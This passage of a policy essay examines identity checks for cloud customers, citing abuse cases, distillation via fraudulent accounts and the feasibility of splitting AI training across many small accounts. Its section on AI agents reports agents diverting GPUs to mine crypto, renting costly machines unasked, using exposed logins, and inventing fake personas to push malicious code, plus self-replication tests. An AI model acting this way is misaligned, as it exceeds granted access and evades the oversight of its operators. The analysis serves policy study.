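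Removing the safeguards from a published model can be cheap too. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did it for less than $200 with a single GPU. Meta had already paid for the expensive training. An ordinary pay-as-you-go account would have been enough once the provider granted the GPU quota.

Egan and Heim's scheme also does not address the computing used to run finished models. They suggest in a footnote that checks should confirm that customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI system trying to copy itself could not rent machines. But running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it, so an AI system could rent enough to run a copy without approaching the threshold. Preventing that would require some check on small accounts.

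Newsom gave a related reason in his message vetoing SB 1047. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Egan and Heim answer that other safeguards, such as intelligence work on suspected attackers and cooperation between government and industry against cybercrime, should deal with these risks. That is a fair reply to the charge that their scheme is incomplete, since they never claimed it was complete. Extending document checks to small accounts also might not fill the gap. The toxic-molecule experiment ran on a private server, where no cloud provider would have seen it. Even on a rented GPU, a provider with the customer's passport on file would still see only a few hours of ordinary use.

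## The case against identity checks for individuals

Opponents of identity checks for individuals make two arguments, often without separating them. The first is that people have a right to rent a server without giving their name, because they use rented servers to publish and to protect their privacy. The second is that providers catch more abuse by watching what accounts do than by recording who holds them.

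A provider that monitors its customers closely may learn more about them than one that keeps copies of their passports but does not monitor their activity.

### Renting a server without giving a name

A person with a small server can publish a website that no social media company can take down. They can run a VPN, which hides their browsing from their internet provider, or a relay for Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site. A newsroom can use a server to receive leaked documents. Some of these people would be in danger if a hostile government learned their names.

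Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a comment on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, argues on behalf of ordinary American users. The group lists private photo storage, Bitcoin nodes, AI models and VPNs among the things people run on rented servers. It predicts that most Americans would abandon domestic providers rather than hand over their details, but offers no evidence. It also says police can already get customer records with a warrant, although a warrant is of little use if the provider never recorded a real name.

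Identity checks would probably do the most harm to people abroad. i2Coalition, a trade body for web hosts, data centres and domain companies, warned in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that checks would most hurt people under repressive regimes who rely on VPNs, forums and file storage. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), reports that at least one expert feared such customers would avoid American services in case their own countries' security agencies obtained the records. CCIA added that foreign governments might copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists.

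### How far the case law reaches

The Consumer Choice Center warns of a threat to free speech in its paper's title, but its legal argument is about due process and the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. It cites no decision on anonymous speech.

Opponents of identity checks could cite Supreme Court decisions that protect anonymous speech. In Talley v. California (1960), the Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on handbills that did not name the people behind them. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), it overturned a $100 fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The law in Watchtower v. Stratton (2002) was closer to an identity check. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor's office before promoting a cause door to door, and the Court objected partly because registering made them give up their anonymity.

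All three laws directly regulated the spread of ideas. A rule on renting computers regulates a commercial service, which one customer may use for a political blog and another for backups, and courts usually give governments more leeway with such laws. The blogger would also stay anonymous to readers, since only the provider would know their name.

Hotels may be a better comparison. Los Angeles required them to keep a register of guests and to check photo identification for anyone who paid cash or arrived without a reservation. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part that let police inspect the register on demand without giving the hotel a chance to seek review first. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place. The ruling supports the Consumer Choice Center's complaint about giving customer data to police without a judge's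 involvement, but gives little support to its complaint about collecting the data.

Opponents of checks could find more support in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), in which the Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, which the state had gathered from every registered charity and seldom used. However, a cloud provider's customer records are not a government file and do not record membership in or support for a group. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Court let Texas require pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, so a check on lawful speech can survive if its aim is important enough.

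Dissidents abroad have the weakest constitutional claim against identity checks, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks only for foreign customers. The First Amendment also restrains only governments, so a cloud provider that chooses to require a passport does not violate anyone's right to free speech.

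Ordinary statutes may protect customers better. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, noted that the Stored Communications Act stops providers from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without legal process, such as a subpoena. BSA was objecting to the proposal's reports on AI training, but the same law would cover verified names collected through identity checks.

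A court would probably uphold some form of identity rule for server rentals, but the government would be more likely to lose if the rule covered services used mainly for publishing. i2Coalition feared that Commerce's definition could cover every blog-hosting platform, while BSA thought the definition excluded services that only let customers use the provider's own software. On BSA's reading, people could still blog without an identity check, and the rule would burden speech much less.

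### The argument from method

NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. It preferred that more providers adopt the anti-abuse methods the better ones already use. But it had seen no rigorous study comparing the options, and it could not say how common the abuse was. Its conclusion is the judgement of people who know the industry, and they had no more data than the government had for the opposite view.

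The people behind the study also had something at stake, since Amazon's chief security officer and Broadcom's chief executive led it. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reports that the Biden administration responded angrily, with a senior official saying that "responsible companies understand who their customers are". Mark Montgomery, who had run a congressional commission on cyber defence, said the study made him wonder whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards.

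The agreement among the trade bodies that commented in 2024 adds less to the case against identity checks than it might seem to. They relied heavily on NSTAC's findings, and their members would have borne the cost of the checks. They did not work in isolation either, since i2Coalition also signed a joint letter with other associations.

Only i2Coalition asked for an exemption that would cover nearly every small account. It wanted to exempt all "mass-market" products, those designed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses, as long as the provider's terms let it suspend customers it suspected of breaking the law. Otherwise, it warned, cautious companies would demand sensitive details from people who wanted "even just to try their products". For larger products, i2Coalition would have accepted an American internet address as proof that a customer was American. An attacker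 can get such an address from the kind of cheap server that i2Coalition wanted to exempt, so its plan would have left very little of the rule in effect.

CCIA was more worried about free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. It said that small businesses and civil society groups depend on these services, and that providers would cut them to pay for identity checks.

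BSA asked that customers be able to use an account while the provider is still verifying them. It did not discuss trial accounts, but this change would affect them. A student could start work at once, but so could an attacker who needs a server for only an afternoon. BSA thought identity checks could play an important role for the most capable AI models, and suggested limiting AI reports to foreign customers with access to about 10^26 FLOP.

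SIIA (2024), whose members include cloud companies and publishers, likewise said nothing specific about trials or individuals. It wanted Commerce to focus the rule on preventing abuse instead of identifying customers. It also said it knew of no major provider anywhere that used procedures like those proposed, which is hard to reconcile with Alibaba Cloud's real-name registration in China.

### What an abuse-deterrence program does

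The proposal already contained a version of what SIIA wanted. A provider could skip identity checks if Commerce approved its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, notes that an exemption could apply to a specific type of account, so a provider could in principle have sought one for its free trials alone. An exempt provider would still have had to report large AI training runs by foreign customers.

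*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes in detail how such programs work. Kelly and Saade wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with some funding from Microsoft and advice from a working group made up mainly of cloud providers. Their account and NSTAC's suggest what would happen to someone who signed up for a free trial through a VPN with a new email address.

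The provider would first check whether the customer's internet address, phone number, payment details and device fit together. If the account looked risky, the provider might ask the customer to turn off the VPN or hold an identity document up to the camera. In rare cases, it might pay another company for a full identity check. A customer who raised no concern would get access without further questions, but probably with a low quota. Some providers also block the port that mail servers use, to stop new machines from sending spam.

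The provider would then watch the account's usage and billing, and any outside complaints. If the machine started attacking other computers, the provider could limit or suspend it and profile the account to help recognise similar ones later.

This alternative is a form of stepped check, and it would not suit people who want to stay anonymous. The best practices that Kelly and Saade endorse would ban prepaid cards and cryptocurrency, except through payment services that carry out their own KYC. Someone who didn't have to show a passport would still have to give their name to a bank.

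Providers can also see only part of their customers' behaviour. Banks can examine the content of a transaction, as NSTAC points out, whereas cloud providers have to judge from the outside. Judging from the outside works well for a machine that sends out a flood of traffic but badly for one that passes on a hacker's connection, which was one of the main abuses the government wanted to stop. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group called such workloads "very light and hard to detect".

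### Why the exemption looked unworkable

The trade bodies liked the idea of the exemption but doubted that anyone would use it. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, called the conditions fairly stringent, with regular updates and staff training among them. i2Coalition thought meeting them could take more work than identifying customers.

The i2Coalition also feared that an exempt provider would end up asking customers for identity evidence anyway. An approved program would have to look for warning signs, and one of the factors to consider was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can judge only if it has collected some. Commerce might have accepted a program that examined documents only when a customer supplied them, but the proposal didn't say so.

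The exemption procedure was a more serious problem. CCIA complained that Commerce set no deadline for deciding on exemptions and could revoke one at any time, without notice or appeal. A provider with no identification program would be breaking the law as soon as it lost its exemption. The safe choice was therefore to build the program from the start, and a company that had already paid for one would have little reason to seek an exemption.

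Kelly and Saade wanted deterrence programs, rather than identity checks, to be the normal route. Under their proposal, Commerce would pause the deadline for identity checks while a provider tried in good faith to set up a program, and would give the provider a chance to fix any faults before revoking approval. BSA proposed an automatic exemption for companies that meet recognised standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. That would be quicker, but such a certificate mostly shows that a company protects its own systems, not that it stops customers from attacking other people's.

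The Consumer Choice Center objected to what providers would do to qualify for the exemption. Commerce would have counted voluntary cooperation with police, including access to forensic information, in a provider's favour. The group thought this would reward companies for handing over more customer data than the law requires. The rights argument differs here from the method argument, since the trade bodies wanted an easier exemption.

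### The banned customer who comes back

The best objection to monitoring behaviour instead of checking identity is that providers can detect abuse only after it has begun. NSTAC concedes that by the time a provider detects an attack, the attacker may have abandoned the server and moved to another.

Suspending the account also leaves the attacker free to open another, as supporters of universal checks point out. The provider may recognise the device, the card or the pattern of use, but a careful attacker changes all three. Other providers may not know about the ban. Kelly and Saade propose a consortium in which companies would share warning signs and train a common detection system without pooling their customers' data. This could make it harder for attackers to move between providers, although Kelly and Saade expect to build it in stages. The system would still have to infer that two accounts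 belonged to one person.

Kelly and Saade observe that KYC in banking involves identifying customers and then monitoring them for as long as they hold the account. Cloud providers could also do both. The trade bodies answer that spending on identity checks leaves less money for monitoring. That is a fair point about budgets, but it does not show that a recorded identity is useless.

A provider also can't solve the problem by asking for a document only once an account looks suspicious. An honest customer may comply, but an abuser can abandon the account without revealing who they are. To recognise a banned customer by name, the provider would have to record every customer's name before any of them did anything wrong.

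## How much harm is done through disposable small accounts

Asking every customer for a name in advance makes more sense if throwaway accounts do a lot of damage. The evidence is patchy. Security firms have studied one gang of cryptocurrency miners in detail, Microsoft has described a group that steals gift cards, and Anthropic has counted the accounts that it says Chinese competitors used to copy its models.

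### Mining on free accounts

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by having computers perform long calculations. The coins are usually worth less than the cost of renting an ordinary machine to mine them, so mining on rented machines is profitable only if somebody else covers the bill. Miners can avoid paying by using free tiers and trials, a practice security researchers call "freejacking".

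The best-documented case is PurpleUrchin, a campaign that the cloud security company Sysdig discovered in 2022. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how the campaign automatically opened free accounts and ran small cryptocurrency mining programs in them. It mainly targeted services that build and test software for programmers and give each account some free machine time. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, which stores code, 2,000 on Heroku, which hosts small applications, and 900 on a service called Buddy.

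GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes of machine time a month. Morin estimates that each of the miners' accounts cost the provider $15 a month on GitHub and $7 to $10 on the other services. If all the accounts Sysdig found had used their full allowance, the providers would together have lost $21,000 to $29,000 a month.

The miners made far less than that. Morin estimates that they would have needed several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137, or roughly $750 of computing for every dollar earned. The $103,000 is what a paying customer would be charged, so GitHub's own costs were probably lower. Morin accepts that mining on the scale Sysdig saw may not cost a provider much, but warns that honest customers could face higher prices or slower machines if it spreads.

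A second investigation, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (January 2023), found a much larger operation. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 250 gigabytes of data from the campaign and traced the group's activity back to August 2019. It counted more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. At its peak, in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Its software solved the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots and collected the emailed codes automatically, so GitHub's contact check did little to slow it down.

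The group also ran up bills and left them unpaid, using card details that Unit 42 believes were fake or stolen. One of the largest unpaid bills Unit 42 found was only $190, though it suspected others were larger.

Neither firm estimates the total cost, but their figures allow a rough guess. If each of the 130,000 accounts used one month's free allowance, worth $7 to $15, the total would be between $0.9 million and $2 million, spread over about three years and several companies. The real figure could be higher if the unpaid bills were large. It could also be much lower, since Morin found that the group used each of its GitHub projects for only a day or two. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Salesforce, which owns Heroku, could easily absorb that loss, but it would matter more to a small hosting company.

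If several thousand accounts earn $137 between them, each one is worth a few cents to the miner. Any check that costs the miner even a dollar per account would wipe out the profit, even if it didn't involve a passport. This kind of abuse is therefore a decent argument for phone and card checks on free accounts but a weak one for document checks.

Mining has harmed honest users mostly by leading companies to cut free services. Morin says this sort of abuse has led many providers to change their free trials. Docker, a company whose tools package software, stopped offering free automated builds in 2021 and blamed miners. In August 2022, Heroku announced it would end its free plans that November. Bob Wise, who ran Heroku, said its staff were spending an extraordinary amount of effort on fraud and abuse. Free plans cost money even when nobody abuses them, so abuse may not have been the only reason.

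PurpleUrchin's GitHub sign-ups peaked in the same month Heroku ended its free plans. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if miners move to another free offer when one closes.

Google also cut the free daily allowances for its Gemini models in December 2025. Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product, blamed large-scale fraud as well as heavy demand. But he said the fraud was on paid accounts, so checking only free users would have missed it.

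### Attacks from trials, student accounts and fake charities

When cryptocurrency miners steal computing power, the provider bears most of the loss and can decide how much to spend on preventing it. When an attacker uses a free account to steal from someone else, the provider loses only a little computing time, so it has less reason to act and the case for a government rule is stronger.

Microsoft's *Inside the growing risk of gift card fraud* (May 2024) gives the clearest published example. It describes Storm-0539, a group based in Morocco that steals from large retailers, luxury brands and fast-food chains. The group tricks employees into giving up their logins, finds the system that issues gift cards, creates new cards and sells them. Microsoft has seen the group steal up to $100,000 a day from certain companies.

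Storm-0539 launched some of these attacks from virtual machines in free trials and student accounts, which typically last 30 days. It also posed as American charities, using copies of real charities' tax documents, to request the free or discounted services that cloud companies offer to nonprofits. Microsoft says the group wanted to avoid paying for servers and to look like a legitimate organisation, but doesn't say how often the charity scheme worked.

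The thefts were much larger than anything the miners earned, and required very little computing power. An identity rule that applied only to customers large enough to train a leading AI model would not have covered Storm-0539. This supports the case for checks on every account.

The share of the theft due to free accounts is harder to estimate, because the same group also used pay-as-you-go accounts and cloud accounts it had broken into. A gang that can steal $100,000 in a day can afford a small server, so ending free trials would hardly have slowed it. Tying each trial to a real person might have done more, if the check worked. The charity scheme shows how such a check could fail, because the tax documents it used were genuine but belonged to somebody else. AWS's document check in India, as the company describes it, has the same weakness.

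Most of Microsoft's advice is for retailers, and includes watching their gift card systems closely and protecting employees' logins. It also suggests verifying people who buy domain names, since the group relied on web addresses that resembled real ones. It does not suggest stricter checks on cloud trials, which Microsoft itself offers.

Microsoft does not say how many trial or student accounts were involved, and NSTAC had no figure for the wider problem of foreign hackers renting American servers.

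Attackers can easily find fake accounts. Arkose Labs' *Microsoft disrupts credentials marketplace, warns of gift card fraud, OAuth abuse* reports that Microsoft used a court order to shut down a marketplace offering 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Cloud trials also require a phone number and a card, so this figure does not represent 750 million cloud trials.

### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

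Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the largest published case involving AI. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the paper accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this ban.

Anthropic says the developers were practising distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can save much of the time and money needed to develop the same abilities independently.

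| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

These add up to more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests, so volume alone might not have made a typical account stand out. Some accounts must have been much busier, because Moonshot used only "hundreds", an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so these averages don't show how many requests an account sent per day.

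The developers reached Claude through companies that resell access without permission. These resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic directly and some on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

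Abusers most often set up fraudulent accounts through programs for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. These programs are for people with a particular status, such as students or founders, and an abuser can get in by faking it. Storm-0539 did much the same with its charities and student accounts. Anthropic doesn't break down the 24,000 accounts by route, so it isn't clear how many came through ordinary sign-up.

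Anthropic caught the campaigns by watching how the accounts behaved. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

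This evidence supports both sides of the argument about identity checks. Monitoring uncovered the campaigns and in some cases led to specific researchers, which a copy of a passport might never have done. But by then the developers had already made millions of exchanges, and bans achieved little against resellers with thousands of accounts in reserve.

The amount of harm is less clear than the number of accounts. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance. But it does not show how much the 16 million exchanges improved any of the three developers' models. Anthropic also competes with these developers and supports the export controls it says they are undermining, so it has reasons to present the damage as serious.

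### What carries over to rented chips

The 24,000 accounts were used to buy answers from a model that was already running, not to rent chips, so Anthropic's report is not evidence that anyone has trained a model by spreading the work across small cloud accounts.

It does show that one organisation can run 20,000 accounts at once and keep going when some of them are closed. A limit on each account therefore doesn't limit the operator's total use. That should worry cloud providers as much as AI developers, and cloud providers could look for some of the same clues, such as shared payment methods and accounts that start and stop together.

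Other parts of the Claude case apply less well to training models on cloud accounts. Each question to Claude stands alone, so a reseller can send it through any available account. The chips in a training job have to keep exchanging results, so splitting the job among accounts is technically much harder. Quotas would also be an obstacle, since someone with 20,000 new AWS accounts might still have no access to GPUs.

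Detection might be harder for a cloud provider, though. Anthropic could see that hundreds of accounts were sending variations of the same prompt, while a cloud provider would normally have only billing records and usage patterns.

Accounts like these also differ legally, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal probably would not have covered them. To prevent another case like Anthropic's, a government would also need a rule for AI developers, or would have to leave the checks to the developers.

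### AI agents that rent their own computers

So far the account holders have all been people. But AI agents can now use a web browser and fill in forms, so in principle one could rent a computer and run a copy of itself there. Egan and Heim wanted identity checks to prevent this.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

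The models did best at the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, where a provider might check a customer's identity. They were worse at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. The tests were simplified, though, and AISI warns that success in them does not guarantee success in the real world. At the time, it thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process outside the laboratory.

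The trends report gives no separate score for passing identity checks. AISI's original RepliBench paper, from April 2025, found that models could rent cloud machines but struggled with know-your-customer checks. This suggests that document checks were a real obstacle for an agent acting alone, at least for early 2025 models.

Models have improved much since then, and AISI appears to have published no newer results on replication as of the end of October 2026. Claude Code can reportedly open an AWS account for its user, but an agent acting alone would first have to get a phone number and a means of payment.

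Agents have also misused computing power outside such tests, but in the incidents made public so far, they seem to have used existing access. ROME, an agent that a research team linked to Alibaba was training, tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team's paper, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, reports that the agent diverted GPUs already set aside for its training. It opened no new account, so an identity check at sign-up would have made no difference.

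In another case, the victim was the agent's own operator. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that an agent with access to an AWS account rented five large machines in May 2026 without asking anyone. Its task was to scan a hobbyist computer network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. It ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations to pay it.

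A low quota would have helped there, but knowing the operator's name would not have. Each of the five machines had 48 vCPUs, so an account with the default quota of five vCPUs in AWS's European cloud could not have started even one.

Agents have also used other people's accounts, which can work as well for them as new ones. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that in July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing tests used exposed logins for at least four outside services and ran code in an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a compute provider.

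The closest case to an agent opening disposable accounts for itself occurred that same month, during AISI's own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that invented several people and gave them GitHub accounts to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused. The agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which other agents later found and used. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it recorded unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 test runs. None of the reported behaviour involved renting computing power, but the agents evidently could create false identities and pass accounts on to one another.

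Mandatory document checks would make it harder for an AI agent to rent a machine for itself, since it has no passport or face to show. There is no public case of an agent opening its own cloud account and escaping to it, so for now the checks would be a precaution against something models may soon be able to do.

### The missing share

None of these reports gives the share of small accounts that are abusive, because they count fraudulent accounts but not honest ones. PurpleUrchin's 100,723 Heroku accounts, for example, could have been a large or tiny share of Heroku's free accounts.

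The share of new accounts that are abusive matters because an identity check affects everyone who signs up. Suppose a document check stops half of all abusers and also drives away 5% of honest users. If 1% of 10,000 new accounts are abusive, the check stops 50 abusers and loses 495 honest users. If 20% are abusive, it stops 1,000 abusers and loses 400 honest users. I made up these percentages, but a provider would need the real ones to judge whether the check was worthwhile.

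The published cases are also a poor sample. Security firms write about unusually large or clever operations, and they often sell protection against them. Undetected abuse is missing from the sample. Even a reliable figure for the share of accounts that are abused would be a poor measure of harm, because one trial account used by Storm-0539 could do more damage than thousands of accounts that each mine a few cents' worth of cryptocurrency.

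Providers could fill much of this gap from their own records. They know how many accounts they close for abuse, whether each was a free trial, a student account or an ordinary paid one, and how much computing power it used before closure. If they published those figures each year, along with the number of closures they later reversed, governments could see which types of account cause most of the abuse before deciding whose identity to check.

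## Whether a large training job can be split across small accounts

American banks must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a single day. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, when the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. Other banks then reported far more transactions, and some customers began splitting large sums across accounts or days to keep each piece below $10,000. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, though Egan and Heim date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001. The crime is avoiding the report, so customers can be guilty even if they earned the money honestly.

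If identity checks apply only above a threshold of computing power, someone could try to avoid them by splitting a training job among many accounts, each too small to trigger a check. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares it to money laundering. No general law prohibits this in cloud computing, although opening several free trials breaks the provider's terms.

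A large training job is harder to split across accounts than a sum of money, because its chips have to keep exchanging results. Somebody who splits a job needs enough accounts to supply the computing power and a way to make the chips rented through them work together.

### How many accounts it would take

The number of accounts needed is the job's total FLOP divided by the FLOP each account can pay for. As before, the assumed chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use and costs $3 per GPU-hour.

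The speed is realistic. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is training a large model on 11 Nvidia racks with 72 chips each. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the job at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three months, which works out to 4.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

The assumed price of $3 an hour is less certain. Cruz's *Orion-100B* lists about $50 an hour for a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips in mid-2026, and $1.25 an hour for a single A100, an older chip. At the speeds these chips have reached in training, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^17 FLOP on either. The chip assumed here would give the same amount per dollar at $5 an hour, so assuming $3 is a little generous to the person splitting the job.

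At $3 per GPU-hour, a $300 trial credit buys 100 GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. A job of 10^26 FLOP would need about 700,000 such trials. A job of 10^23 FLOP, roughly what Meta used for its smallest Llama 2 model in 2023, would need about 700.

A $350,000 startup credit award would buy 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than enough for the smaller job. About 600 such awards would cover the larger one. The table shows how the answer changes with the credit, the price and the target. The $25,000 and $350,000 awards are illustrative.

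| Credit per account | Price per GPU-hour | FLOP per account | Accounts for 10^23 | Accounts for 10^25 | Accounts for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 2,100 | 210,000 | 2.1 million |
| $300 | $2 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 460 | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| $300 | $3 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 700 | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| $300 | $5 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| $25,000 | $3 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 | 830 | 8,300 |
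| $350,000 | $2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1 | 40 | 400 |
| $350,000 | $3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1 | 60 | 600 |
| $350,000 | $5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, a training job of 10^26 FLOP costs about $208 million, however many accounts share it. If the accounts run on free credit, the providers pay, and they would surely notice giving away that much. A job of 10^23 FLOP costs about $208,000, which a large provider might not notice.

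The number of accounts needed also falls as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then three years from now, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would require about 3,200 trials or three of the largest awards.

A job of 10^26 FLOP would need about 28,000 paid accounts if each used only as much as the hobbyist who rents a chip every weekend for a year. But a person trying to stay below a high threshold has no reason to use such small accounts. If providers checked only customers who used 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more, roughly the amount that went into GPT-4, six accounts spending about $35 million each would be enough, and checking hobbyists' identities would not prevent that.

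### What stops free trials from adding up

No number of the trial accounts offered in August 2026 would be enough for a large training job, because of the GPU and quota limits described earlier. The table shows what would happen if providers dropped these limits, which is a good reason to keep them.

Even a trial with 100 GPU-hours would last just over four days with one chip running nonstop. To finish a job of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the length of Google's trial, somebody would need about 32,000 chips running at once and 7,700 new accounts every day to replace the ones that ran out. The PurpleUrchin miners opened GitHub accounts almost that fast at their peak, but GitHub didn't ask them for a payment card, and their mining programs ran independently. In a training job, each expired account would remove a chip from a shared calculation.

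Quotas on paid accounts slow a job down but don't limit the total computing it can use. If each account could rent one machine with eight chips, the 90-day job would need about 4,000 accounts. On AWS, the developer would first have to request a quota of 192 vCPUs for each account.

Memory is another obstacle. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory for each one. An A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can therefore train a model of at most five billion parameters by itself. The leading models are far larger, so one copy has to be split across many chips, which exchange data constantly.

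### How separate sites train one model

Inside a data centre, chips exchange data over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how this would affect training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every batch of data. Over a home connection, each exchange would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed to train the model would take about 5,000 years.

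Rented machines have faster connections than homes. The chips in Cruz's experiment typically uploaded at 856 megabits a second, which would shorten the wait to about 350 years.

Researchers have got around the problem by making the exchanges smaller and less frequent. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data. After a set number of steps, the sites share the overall changes to their copies, average them, and continue from the same updated model. Epoch AI reports that sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Developers can reduce traffic further by compressing the changes before sending them.

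With this method, however, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Other developers instead divide the model into slices. Each site runs one slice and passes its results to the site that holds the next. This lets a person with a single chip take part, but the sites have to communicate much more often.

DiLoCo also gets less out of each FLOP as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. The job would then need more than four million trials instead of 700,000.

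*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers enforcing limits on AI by restricting the connections between groups of chips so that nobody could use them together for training. It acknowledges that low-communication training methods make such restrictions less effective.

A company that owns all the chips can split training across regions with very little loss in performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests with its Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

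### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on chips in many places connected over the internet, usually with volunteers or paid contributors. The table compares their main runs with Marin's, which uses ordinary methods. Where a developer doesn't report a run's FLOP, the table uses a standard estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words).

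| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 112 chips in total | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at once, with at least eight chips each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips in five data centres | About 65% of normal speed |
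| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines | 63% of a data centre's efficiency |
| Marin (2026), ordinary training | 535 billion, 23 billion active at a time | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 chips | – |

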